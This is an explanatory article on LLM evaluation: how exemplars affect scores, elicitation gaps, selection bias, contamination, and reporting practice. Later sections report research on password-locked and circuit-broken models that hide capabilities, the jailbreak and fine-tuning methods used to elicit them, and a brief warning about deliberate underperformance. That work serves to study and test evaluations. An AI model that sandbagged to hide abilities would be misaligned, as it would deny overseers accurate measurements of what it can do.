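The first factor is the probability that the model writes this reasoning, given the question and the exemplars. The second is the probability that it then gives this answer. Because D appears in both, the exemplars can lead the model to reason badly or to give the wrong answer after reasoning well.

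*From Harm to Help* describes two ways this might happen. In the first, the test question looks so much like the exemplar that the model copies steps that don't apply. One chemistry question asked the model to identify a compound in a chain of reactions, and the exemplar also described such a chain. The model identified the compound as an alkyl halide, although the question's infrared data indicated a different kind.

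The main example of copying is less convincing. The worked example split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each added up to about 18. The test question was about arranging the same digits into a number divisible by 22, and the model concluded that the digits in odd and even positions must each add up to 18. The researchers present this as a mistake. But the digits total 36, and if each is used once, the number is divisible by 11 only when both sums are 18. The step the model supposedly copied was therefore correct, though the model still had to make the last digit even.

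In the second kind of failure, the exemplar contains a useful method, but the model misapplies it. To calculate how far a particle travels before it decays, one exemplar found its lifetime at rest, lengthened this to allow for time dilation, and multiplied by the speed. The test question needed the same three steps, but the model skipped the second and got too short a distance. In another case, the question ruled out three occupied chairs in a row, but the model also ruled out two in a row.

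These cases illustrate the two failures but don't show how often they happen or how much of the loss they explain. A model can also make such mistakes without exemplars, so the researchers would have to count them in both conditions before attributing them to the exemplars.

In one test, the researchers had the model write its reasoning with an exemplar in the prompt, then deleted the exemplar and had the model answer from the question and its reasoning alone. This replaces p(y | x, z, D) with p(y | x, z). Deleting the exemplar consistently worked better than leaving it in place but worse than a zero-shot prompt, so some of the harm must have occurred while the model was reasoning.

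### Using an exemplar without copying it

The researchers also developed a method called Insight-to-Solve, or I2S, that keeps the exemplar's reasoning away from the final solution. It has four steps:

1. The model compares the test question with the exemplar's question, without solving either.
2. It uses this comparison to pick out methods in the exemplar's reasoning that might apply to the test question.
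3. It reasons about the test question using those methods, without seeing the exemplar's reasoning.
4. It answers from the test question and its new reasoning.

With this method, GPT-4.1's score on AIME 2025 rose from 34.0% to 48.0%, or 21 more correct answers out of 150 over five runs. The lower score came from a zero-shot prompt, so the 14-point gain measures how much better GPT-4.1 did with the whole procedure than with the question alone, not how much exemplars had harmed it.

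Some of that gain may have come from the extra work rather than the exemplar. I2S runs the model several times for each question, and a longer version, I2S+, also has the model check and revise its reasoning. For three smaller models, the researchers compared both versions with a majority vote over repeated answers to the bare question. These are the AIME scores:

| Model | Zero-shot | Vote of 3 | I2S | Vote of 32 | I2S+ |
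|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0% | 46.7% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 51.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0% | 51.3% | 54.0% | 62.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0% | 39.3% | 41.3% | 44.7% | 42.7% |

I2S beat a vote over three attempts by only 1.3 to 2.7 points, and a vote over 32 beat I2S+ every time. On GPQA, I2S and the vote over three scored almost the same. These models may get something useful from an exemplar, but they could do about as well by making more attempts without one.

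### Are exemplars ignored or harmful?

Cheng and colleagues found that strong models ignore exemplars, while *From Harm to Help* found that exemplars make reasoning models worse. These findings would contradict each other if "ignore" meant that exemplars had no effect, but Cheng and colleagues' own results show that the word is too strong.

On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B got 183 questions wrong with the zero-shot prompt and 182 wrong with eight exemplars, but only 91 questions were wrong with both. Adding exemplars corrected 92 answers and made 91 others wrong. This changed the result on 14% of the 1,319 questions, but the score moved by less than 0.1 points. Gains and losses also largely cancelled out with Hua and colleagues' templates.

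These changes don't show that Llama used the reasoning in the exemplars, because almost any change to a prompt can alter an early word in the output and therefore the words that follow. But the changed results limit what the experiment can rule out. With 183 of them, the standard error of the difference is √183 / 1,319, or about 1.0 point, so exemplars could have a true average effect of up to 2 points in either direction.

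Cheng and colleagues' results also count against the idea that exemplars have no effect on models, because exemplars with solutions from Qwen2.5-Max worked better than the standard ones. A more cautious conclusion is that strong models learn little mathematics from exemplars, but exemplars still influence what they write.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different conditions. Cheng and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, mostly with short exemplars, on two benchmarks that were fairly manageable for those models. *From Harm to Help* used reasoning models, much harder questions, and exemplars thousands of tokens long that closely resembled the test question. These conditions give a model more to copy and less space for its own reasoning. Even in Cheng and colleagues' easier conditions, exemplars tended to lower scores on MATH, the harder of the two benchmarks.

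Neither study shows which of these differences matters most. Researchers could test this by giving the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1's solutions with the words shuffled, as Cheng and colleagues did with Qwen2.5. Length would be the likely cause if the shuffled solutions did as much harm as the readable ones, while copying would be more likely if only the readable ones did harm.

More exemplars don't always make reasoning models worse. In Chung and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B did better on number theory with 64 of its own solutions as exemplars than with 16. The problems were easier than AIME problems, and the researchers reused the same exemplars for many questions instead of picking the closest matches for each one. So giving a reasoning model exemplars isn't enough by itself to cause the harm.

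### Tests on models from 2026

More recent models don't follow a single pattern. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, tested seven open models with and without exemplars containing short reasoning. These are their results on 238 GSM8K questions, with the average time the model took for each:

| Model | Zero-shot score | Few-shot score | Zero-shot time | Few-shot time |
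|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 79.4% | 68.1% | 8.9 s | 14.3 s |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 79.0% | 75.2% | 4.9 s | 5.4 s |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 69.3% | 71.0% | 4.5 s | 4.5 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78.2% | 80.7% | 14.3 s | 14.7 s |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.0% | 81.9% | 6.7 s | 6.7 s |
| Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning | 18.1% | 31.5% | 8.3 s | 8.2 s |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 4.2% | 2.1% | 9.7 s | 9.7 s |

With so few questions, differences of two or three points could easily be chance. The largest Gemma model's 11-point fall is less likely to be chance, but it may not mean that the model reasoned worse. The model took about 60% longer per question with exemplars, which suggests that it wrote more, and the researchers stopped every output at 512 tokens. If the exemplars led it to write longer solutions, the limit would have cut off more of them before the answer.

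The Phi-4-Reasoning scores are an even weaker measure of reasoning, because the strict extractor found no answer in at least 95% of the model's GSM8K outputs. When Manik and Wang searched the same outputs less strictly, exemplars raised the score by 5.4 points, from 45.4% to 50.8%. With the strict extractor, exemplars had lowered it by 2.1 points.

Exemplars can also hurt models on simple tasks that need no written reasoning. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four subjects. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall for each subject and has a maximum of 1. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.91 with no exemplars to 0.64 with two, then recovered to 0.79 with five. GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.84 with none to 0.90 with eight. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.53 with none to 0.86 with one, but fell back to 0.55 with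 eight.

The researchers had already corrected a fault in the program that read Llama 3.3 70B's answers, so that fault doesn't explain the fall in the model's score. One possible cause is that two exemplars can cover at most two of the four subjects, which might lead a model to favour those two, while five exemplars can cover all four. In that case, the fall would be due to the questions chosen for the exemplars rather than the quality of their explanations.

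Examples in the prompt still helped some of the newest models when they had to answer without written reasoning. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus on a puzzle in which fruit names stand for positions in a network. The model had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given position. The researchers set the models' reasoning to low or none, told them not to explain their answers, and limited each response to 16 tokens.

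Accuracy rose substantially as the researchers added exemplars, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% with 32 of them. The models did clearly worse in a control condition where the researchers shuffled the sequence that showed how the fruits were connected, so they were not just using the exemplars to eliminate wrong options. But some of the gain must have come from learning what the task was. The researchers told the models only to complete the pattern, and without exemplars the models had little indication that this meant moving two steps to the right.

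The fruit puzzle differs from GSM8K in two ways that make exemplars more useful. It was unfamiliar, whereas grade-school word problems state their own task and resemble many that models have seen in training. The models also had to answer the puzzle without working through it in writing. So a model's strength alone doesn't determine whether exemplars matter. They can still have a large effect on a current model if the task is unclear or the evaluator prevents the model from reasoning at length.

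### Current scores still depend on the set-up

Leaving out the exemplars removes only one of the ways a test can understate what a model can do. Two cases from 2026 show how large the other effects can be. Neither involves exemplars, so they aren't evidence about how long a worked example should be or who should write it.

The first concerns ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules and goals the model must discover. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, has tested models with two kinds of harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

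In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, but only with a special set-up. It scored 70.3% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). OpenAI had noticed that the set-up could lower an earlier model's scores. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores tripled when its reasoning was kept and long conversations were condensed.

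The adapter changes how the model retains its work and doesn't supply the rules of a puzzle. The higher score didn't come from spending more either, since the GPT-6 Astra run cost about $19,000 with the adapter and $26,000 without it. Someone who saw only the standard result would have concluded that more than a third of the benchmark was too hard for the model, when it could solve nearly all of it.

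The second example is an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, able to take many steps on its own. Its task was to improve the instructions for another model that wrote poems, using scores from a judge whose preferences it didn't know. It could request a fixed number of scores, and when that number was larger, it tended to stop with many of them unused.

The researchers told the agent that near-perfect results were possible and gave it general advice on how to search for them. They also replaced the agent with a new copy whenever it tried to submit its work, and gave the new copy the previous copy's files and a summary. Together, these changes roughly doubled the final score at every budget. On its own, telling GPT-5.5 that the task was learnable raised its score from 0.13 to 0.41.

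That statement gave the agent a fact it could not otherwise have known, so this case is less clear than the ARC-AGI-3 adapter. But the agent still had to work out what the judge liked. The low scores came partly from the agent stopping too soon and making poor use of each score, problems that can't arise in the same way on a benchmark where the model answers each question once.

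## When a prompted score is a lower bound, and how loose it can be

GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter than with the standard harness, so its score with the standard harness was a very loose lower bound on what it could do. A few-shot score is likewise a loose lower bound when the examples in the prompt suit the model badly.

### Defining the elicitation gap

Let s(p) be a model's expected accuracy with prompt p, which is the percentage of questions it would answer correctly if there were an unlimited supply like those in the benchmark. A measured score estimates s(p) from a limited number of questions.

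The evaluator also has to decide which elicitation methods count. The set could be 20 few-shot prompts, or it could also include tools, voting and fine-tuning. C is the model's expected accuracy with the best method in that set, and the elicitation gap is C − s(p).

C is the best accuracy of any prompt in the set, so s(p) ≤ C for any p in it. This holds however good or bad the exemplars are, but it doesn't determine how far s(p) is below C. If s(p) is 60%, C could be anything from 60% to 100%.

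C also depends on which methods are in the set, and adding one can raise C but can't lower it. *Frontier Lag* cites an observation by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, that models which fail zero-shot tests without tools often succeed with better elicitation. A gap of 5 points among few-shot prompts could therefore grow to 30 once tools are allowed. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their definition of possessing a capability excludes abilities that someone with access to the model's parameters could easily bring out by fine-tuning. An evaluator worried about such people needs to include fine-tuning in the set.

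C is the accuracy of the best single method, not the share of questions that at least one method gets right. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measures the second quantity, counting a question if the model answers it correctly under at least one paraphrase. In Cheng and colleagues' GSM8K test, Llama-3.1-8B got 86.2% of questions right with the better of two prompts, but 93.1% right with at least one of them. Nobody could reach 93.1% in practice without knowing which prompt to trust on each question. Guessing also inflates the second measure. A model that guessed at random on four-option questions, making a new guess for each of ten paraphrases, would get about 94% of the questions (1 − 0.75¹⁰) right at least once.

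### When a measured score is too high

The inequality applies to s(p), but a measured score can be higher than s(p). If the excess is larger than the elicitation gap, the measured score is also higher than C, so it isn't a lower bound on C.

Sampling error is one reason a measured score can exceed the model's true accuracy. With 200 questions and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 points, and nearly half of all such tests would give a score above 50%. An evaluator who wants a lower bound with 95% confidence can subtract 1.645 standard errors, which is 5.8 points here, so a measured score of 50% gives a lower bound of about 44%.

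Leaked test questions cause an error that a larger test doesn't reduce. If a model has memorised the answers to 20 of 200 questions and gets half of the other 180 right, it scores 55%, although its accuracy on new questions is 50%. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that developers can miss this when fine-tuning data overlaps with a benchmark, because the training measurements all look normal and the higher score looks just like a real improvement. Finding the overlap takes a separate check, such as a withheld version of the benchmark.

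Lenient marking also raises scores. The extractors described earlier mostly missed correct answers, but one that accepts the right option anywhere in a response will give credit for "the answer is B or C" whenever either is right. If this happens on 10 of 200 questions, the score is 5 percentage points too high.

Lucky guesses are different, because they are part of s(p). A model that knows 40% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest has an expected accuracy of 40 + 60/4 = 55%. That is a valid lower bound on the model's best accuracy, but not on the share of answers it knows, which is only 40%.

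### Choosing the best prompt on the test questions

If an evaluator tries several prompts to reduce the elicitation gap and reports the best prompt's score on the same questions used to pick it, that score is biased upwards. This is because the highest-scoring prompt tends to be one that suited those questions by chance. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) stresses that this can happen without any training.

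Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and the evaluator tests them all on 200 questions. Each score has a standard error of 3.5 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.87 on average, so if the errors are independent, the best score is too high by about

1.87 × 3.54 = 6.6 points.

The evaluator would report about 56.6% on average. Every prompt has a true accuracy of 50%, so C for this set is also 50%, and the reported score is not a lower bound on C.

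In practice the errors are correlated, because the prompts share the same questions. If the questions happen to be easy, all 20 scores rise together, which doesn't help one prompt to beat another. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this by separating the error that candidates share from the error that they don't. Only the unshared part biases the choice. If every pair of scores has correlation r, the bias is

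(average largest draw) × (standard error) × √(1 − r).

With a correlation of 0.5, the 6.6 points become 4.7. That is a realistic value. In the GSM8K test of Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between being right with one prompt and being right with the other was about 0.4. The bias also depends on the number of prompts and questions. These are the average biases for equally good prompts with a true accuracy of 50%:

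| Prompts tried | Test questions | Bias if errors are independent | Bias if correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 4.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 20 | 200 | 6.6 points | 4.7 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 3.0 points | 2.1 points |

Real prompts are rarely all equally good, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. Suppose the true accuracies of the 20 prompts average 50% and have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the same as the random error. If the errors are independent, the measured scores have a standard deviation of 5.0 points, and the best one averages 59.3%. The winning prompt's true accuracy averages about 54.7%, so half of its 9.3-point lead over the average prompt is luck. Even the highest true accuracy among the 20 prompts averages only 56.6%, so the reported score is still above C.

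An evaluator can remove the bias from prompt selection by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring it on another, as in Medprompt's held-out check. The second score then has only ordinary sampling error.

Hu and Tang measured the bias in a more demanding setting, where Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and a program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 held-out questions. When the fixed set had 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on the held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. A small held-out set removes the bias on average, but with 64 new questions, individual estimates of the improvement were still off by about 6 points.

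Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, found smaller differences with eleven open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro. They compared the best prompt's score with a reference score, for which they chose the prompt on one set of questions and scored it on another. The best prompt's score was higher by 3.1 or 1.4 points in mathematics and 1.9 or 1.0 points in law, depending on which software generated the prompts. Such a gap could change whether a new prompt appeared to beat the default. In one mathematics test, Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% with its default prompt and 21.4% with the best new one, but the reference score was 19.3%, slightly below the default.

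Some of the best prompt's advantage over the reference score is probably real, though, and not luck. The reference score averages over all the shortlisted prompts, including weaker ones that a developer would discard, and a prompt that does 3 points better than another gets only about 3% more weight.

Published scores can have the same bias even if nobody intends it. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. Most of the scores developers reported were above the median the researchers obtained over many prompts. A developer may have reported the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

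### Why two lower bounds do not rank two models

Suppose model A has an expected accuracy of 60% with the standard prompt and an elicitation gap of 5 points. Model B has an expected accuracy of 55% and a gap of 20 points.

| Model | Expected accuracy with the standard prompt | Elicitation gap | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5 points | 65% |
| B | 55% | 20 points | 75% |

If model A leads model B by 5 points with the standard prompt, but B can do 10 points better than A, then the gap between capability and prompted score is 15 points larger for B. That difference is more than A's lead, so the prompted scores rank the models in the wrong order, even though both scores are correct lower bounds and both models were given the same prompt. Testing more questions would only confirm that A is ahead with this prompt. To conclude that A is more capable, an evaluator would need evidence that B's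 gap doesn't exceed A's by 5 points or more.

The highest score on a leaderboard also has an upward selection bias, because it is the best of many scores measured with error. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this bias by repeatedly drawing smaller samples of a benchmark's tasks and ranking the models again. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks, the two leaders out of 173 models were tied at 79.2%, and the estimated bias was 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 rises in the top score in 2025 were smaller than that. Across 14 benchmarks, the bias ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Correcting for it makes the leading scores more accurate for the set-ups the developers used, but doesn't estimate how much better each model could do with another set-up.

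### Trends over time

The change in expected accuracy from an old model to a new one is the change in C minus the change in the gap. If an old model scores 40% with a gap of 25 points and a new one scores 60% with a gap of 5 points, C is 65% for both. The benchmark would show a 20-point improvement even though the best achievable accuracy hasn't changed.

Something similar seems to have happened with MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared older and newer models with similar amounts of pretraining compute. The newer models scored higher, but the advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for training on the test task. This includes any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training, such as practising multiple-choice questions. It is different from leaking test questions, and the researchers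 don't regard it as misconduct.

In the original scores, only large models did well on MMLU, as if the ability emerged suddenly at a certain size. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that after the same adjustment, accuracy began to rise at a much smaller scale. Smaller models could apparently do some of the task all along, but the standard test hadn't shown it.

Prompted scores can also understate progress. If new models gain most from tools or long reasoning and the benchmark allows neither, the gap between their scores and what they can do grows while the scores stay flat. Scores therefore understate progress when the standard test suits newer models worse than it suited older ones, and overstate it when the test suits them better.

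### A score below a danger threshold

Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards if a model can answer 70% of the questions in a test of a dangerous skill. If the model's expected accuracy is 75% with at least one reasonable prompt, C is at least 75% and the model is over the threshold. Poorly chosen exemplars can't make that conclusion wrong, but leaked questions or lenient marking could.

A score of 55% doesn't support the opposite conclusion, because C is below 70% only if the elicitation gap is less than 15 points. If the developer allows 5.8 points for sampling error on 200 questions, as above, the gap has to be less than 9.2 points.

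Trying more methods can't prove that the gap is this small, since a better method may remain untried. The developer needs some evidence that the methods tried would have brought the ability out. One way to get it is to test them on models known to have a hidden ability.

### Models with a password

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models of this kind, which they call password-locked, to perform well only with a password. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and the password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. They learned to imitate a weaker model, usually Pythia-1B, when the password was missing. Most of the training prompts for bad answers contained a different sentence in place of the password, so the models learned to perform well only with the right one.

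The researchers then tried to restore the good performance without the password. They tested four tasks: writing code, solving MATH problems, explaining errors in code and answering MMLU questions. On MATH, a locked model solved roughly 3% without the password and about 45% with it, so the elicitation gap is at least 40 points if the set of methods includes the password.

Greenblatt and colleagues tried prompts with one to ten worked examples on the MATH model, and none raised its score unless the prompt also included the password. Paraphrasing the password didn't work either, nor did two simple jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Someone who tested this model with an ordinary few-shot prompt would have found almost no mathematical ability, however well written the examples were.

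Fine-tuning worked much better. When the task required a long answer, training on a single good solution often restored most of the hidden performance. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk about the same experiments, Krasheninnikov (2024) reports that eight solutions restored most of it on MATH. MMLU took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer is a single letter and carries little information. The solutions for code and MATH came from GPT-4, so they didn't have to be in the locked model's own style. Performance also returned on problems unlike those used for fine-tuning. Examples from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others.

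The quality of the solutions mattered more than their number. When the researchers used answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model did better than Llama-7B but stayed well below its hidden level, even with hundreds of examples. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier Claude. If the earlier model was much weaker, such a test could understate what the new one could do.

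The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to check answers but no good solutions to copy. It recovered most of the hidden performance in coding if the locked model sometimes succeeded by chance. It did worse on MATH when the model imitated Pythia-1B, which solves these problems so rarely that there were few correct attempts to reward.

### A harder lock

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested more prompting methods on both ordinary password-locked models and models locked with circuit-breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing on chosen prompts. The researchers used multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction and a set of programming problems.

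On the multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability of both kinds of model. Few-shot prompts worked reasonably well, as did prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the start of the model's answer, and combining methods helped further. Activation steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it runs, did not work. On the programming problems, prompting failed with the circuit-broken models. Only fine-tuning on solutions and training the model not to refuse requests brought out the ability.

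Few-shot prompts therefore worked on some locked models and failed on others. The experiments differ in too many ways for us to tell why. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to ignore wrong passwords, which may have made the lock stronger, and a mathematics solution requires many correct steps, not just one letter as in a multiple-choice answer. But the results show that a method can pass this kind of check on one task and fail on another, so an evaluator who wants to know whether few-shot prompts reveal programming ability can't rely on a test with multiple-choice questions.

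### How far locked models resemble ordinary ones

A locked model's gap is large because researchers made it so. They also trained the model on good answers to the same kind of problem, which may make the ability easier to elicit than it would be in an ordinary model. Greenblatt and colleagues studied this in very small models trained from scratch on a toy task. Unlocking took two to four times as many examples when the lock had been there from the start as when they added it later by fine-tuning.

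A password-locked model follows a simple rule about whether one sentence is in the prompt, while a model that copies overly terse exemplars may lose accuracy gradually as problems need more steps. In a post about the experiments, Roger and Greenblatt call the results a useful sanity check for accidental failures like this, but don't consider locked models a very good stand-in for them. Deliberate underperformance is a separate cause of low scores, and Taylor and colleagues warn that it may be harder to overcome than a password if it comes from the model's own goals or reasoning.

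### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

The researchers know that a locked model had the ability before fine-tuning. With an ordinary model, a higher score after fine-tuning could mean that the prompt had hidden an ability or that the training added one.

The amount and content of the training help show whether it taught the model something new or drew out an existing ability, as in the earlier experiments with a single training problem and with randomly labelled exemplars. A large improvement after one example must come mostly from what the model could already do, whereas thousands of examples could teach it a good deal.

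In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained models in a way that supplies almost no new information. They trained each model by reinforcement learning, first on one problem with a known answer and then on the benchmark's own questions without the answer key, rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often. In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra reasoning training scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. The gap almost disappeared after all the models received Wang and Heckel's training.

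This suggests that the base model's original score was a very loose lower bound. However, the original scores came from several papers with different test conditions, which may account for some of the 27 points. Training on the test questions could also have improved scores on only those questions. To check this, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

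One group of models, those trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead over the base model after all the models had received the same training. Their earlier training had apparently taught them something that practice with the task couldn't. Fine-tuning can therefore both give a model practice with a task and teach it something more, and the size of a gain doesn't show how much comes from each.

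Medical questions gave similar results. Wang and Heckel tested models on diagnosing real hospital cases from the patient's history, examination and test results. After training, the score of MedGemma-3-4B, a small medical model from Google, rose from 69.4% to 86%. Gemma-3-1B's score rose from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%. A score below chance usually means that something besides a lack of knowledge is lowering it, such as the form of the answer.

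A comparison with a weaker model can help separate the two effects. Suppose an evaluator gives the same small training set to the model under test and to a model known to lack the ability. If both improve by 20 points, the training set probably taught the skill or the answer format. If only the model under test improves, it probably had relevant ability already. This isn't conclusive, because a more capable model may also learn faster from the same examples.

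Whether fine-tuning revealed a skill or taught it matters less for some decisions. If a company releases a model's parameters, anyone can fine-tune it, so a dangerous skill that appears after fine-tuning on eight examples is a problem either way. When people can use a model only through prompts, the evaluator has more reason to exclude whatever fine-tuning taught.

Fine-tuning doesn't give a definitive value of C either. Wang and Heckel trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 worked solutions from each of four collections, and its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Training can also hide an ability. When they left out the first step, which has one known answer, a small Qwen model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of the hospital cases and scored 25.0%. Each result after fine-tuning is therefore another lower bound, and a failed attempt doesn't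 show that the ability is missing.

A drop in score after fine-tuning can also mean that the earlier score was too high. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers pretrained small models on data containing copies of the MATH test set, then fine-tuned them on the separate training problems. Fine-tuning made models that had seen few or no copies better at predicting the test solutions, but it made those that had seen more than ten copies worse, apparently because they forgot solutions they had memorised.

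## How to choose and report prompts when testing what a model can do

An evaluator comparing models should usually give them all the same prompt, but to find the most that a particular model can do, the evaluator has to look for a prompt that suits it. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, makes the same distinction. It recommends marking every model's answers in the same way whatever the purpose, but standardising prompts only as far as the purpose requires.

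### One public prompt for every model

A fixed public prompt works well for comparisons. Each model needs only one run, anyone can repeat that run, and evaluators can add a new model without retesting the old ones. No developer gains by spending longer on the wording. When one model is far ahead, the choice of prompt may not affect which model ranks first. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 open models on MMLU with 100 prompt templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct did best overall with every template. On individual subjects, though, most models' scores differed by about 10 points on average between the best template and the worst.

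A public prompt is much less useful for estimating the most a model can do. The International Network warns that a poorly suited prompt "tells you little about what that model could do if prompted appropriately". An evaluator who needs both kinds of result can run both the public prompt and a better one, and report the two scores separately.

### A test with four prompts

The following procedure produces both scores. The evaluator starts with about 1,300 questions with known answers and divides them at random into 300 development questions and 1,000 held-out questions.

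The evaluator first tries a few spare questions by hand and reads the outputs to check that the model finishes its answers within the token limit. The International Network suggests using two to five questions. It also suggests comparing the results with the developer's published scores, because the company running the model may have compressed it or set up the chat template wrongly. Five questions would reveal only a severe fault, so the comparison is worth repeating with the development questions.

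The evaluator then runs four prompts on the 300 development questions:

- A zero-shot prompt in the model's own format, with the chat markers and instructions that its developer recommends. Strong models often do best without exemplars. For a base model, this could be the question alone.
- The benchmark's published exemplars, unchanged. This prompt makes the result comparable with earlier scores.
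- The same exemplar questions, with correct solutions written by the model under test.
- Exemplars that show only the answer format. Placeholder text replaces the question and the reasoning, but the closing phrase and the answer remain. Without the placeholder, the exemplars could lead the model to answer without reasoning.

Comparing the second and third prompts shows whether the style of the reasoning matters for this model. Finding out whether the author or the length is responsible would take the larger experiment described earlier. Comparing the first and fourth shows how much the model gains from seeing the answer format.

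Next, the evaluator picks the prompt with the highest development score and runs both it and the published prompt on the 1,000 held-out questions. Both stages need the benchmark's usual answer extractor and a more thorough one. The evaluator should use the thorough one to choose the prompt, because otherwise the winner may be the prompt whose answers are easiest to extract. Storing the outputs lets the evaluator mark them again later without paying for new ones.

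These invented results show what the evaluator might find:

| Prompt | Development score, thorough extractor | Held-out score, usual extractor | Held-out score, thorough extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 70% | not run | not run |
| Published exemplars | 66% | 62.4% | 66.9% |
| Model's own solutions | 72% | 70.3% | 71.0% |
| Answer format only | 69% | not run | not run |

The model's own solutions lead by 7.9 points with the usual extractor and by 4.1 with the thorough one, so nearly half of the reported gain came from how answers were extracted. The published prompt therefore understates what this model can do by about 4 points, and perhaps by much more, since the evaluator tried only three alternatives.

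The report should give both held-out scores and all four development scores, because the spread shows how much the result depends on the prompt. It should also include the full text of the prompts, the extractors, the number of unreadable answers, the token limit and the model's settings. The International Network adds to this list the company that ran the model and a record of every setting the evaluator tried and discarded. Without that record, a reader can't tell whether the evaluator chose the prompt from four candidates or four hundred.

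### Costs and precision

The procedure takes 4 × 300 + 2 × 1,000 = 3,200 generations, about two and a half times as many as running one prompt on all 1,300 questions. At 2,000 tokens per output and $10 per million tokens, the outputs would cost $64. A reasoning model that writes ten times as much would cost $640. Reading a sample of the failed answers may well cost more than this in staff time.

If the model gets 70% of the held-out questions right, the standard error is

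√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 points.

The 95% margin of error is therefore about 2.8 points either way. The difference between the two held-out scores has a similar margin if their correlation is 0.5, as in the earlier examples.

The development scores are less precise, with standard errors of about 2.6 points, so a prompt that leads by 2 points may not be the better one. If two prompts are nearly equal, though, picking the worse one barely lowers the final score.

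The International Network suggests a different split as a starting point, with 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. With 1,300 questions, that would leave 260 to 390 for the final score and nearly double its standard error. A large tuning set makes sense for someone trying many prompts, but choosing among four takes fewer questions. The network also notes that the number of questions usually matters more than the percentage.

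Some benchmarks are too small for this procedure. AIME, for instance, has 30 questions a year, so an evaluator would have to take development questions from earlier years. If the published exemplars score highest in the first stage, the second stage needs only one prompt, and the evaluator can skip 1,000 generations or use them to test the second-best prompt.

### Estimating performance over many prompts

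Four prompts are too few to show how a model does across all the prompts people might reasonably use. *State of What Art?* recommends testing many paraphrases, and the conclusion can then depend on whether you report the average or the best score. On a set of simple language tasks, models based on LLaMA did about as well as models based on T5 when each had its best instructions, but worse on average because they did badly on many of the paraphrases.

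*Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, uses six prompts for each multiple-choice task and four for each task that requires written text. It reports the minimum, maximum and average scores, along with a combined score. No prompt was best on every task. One that described the task and the output format had the worst results for finding names in a text, but the best average for suggesting substitutes for a word.

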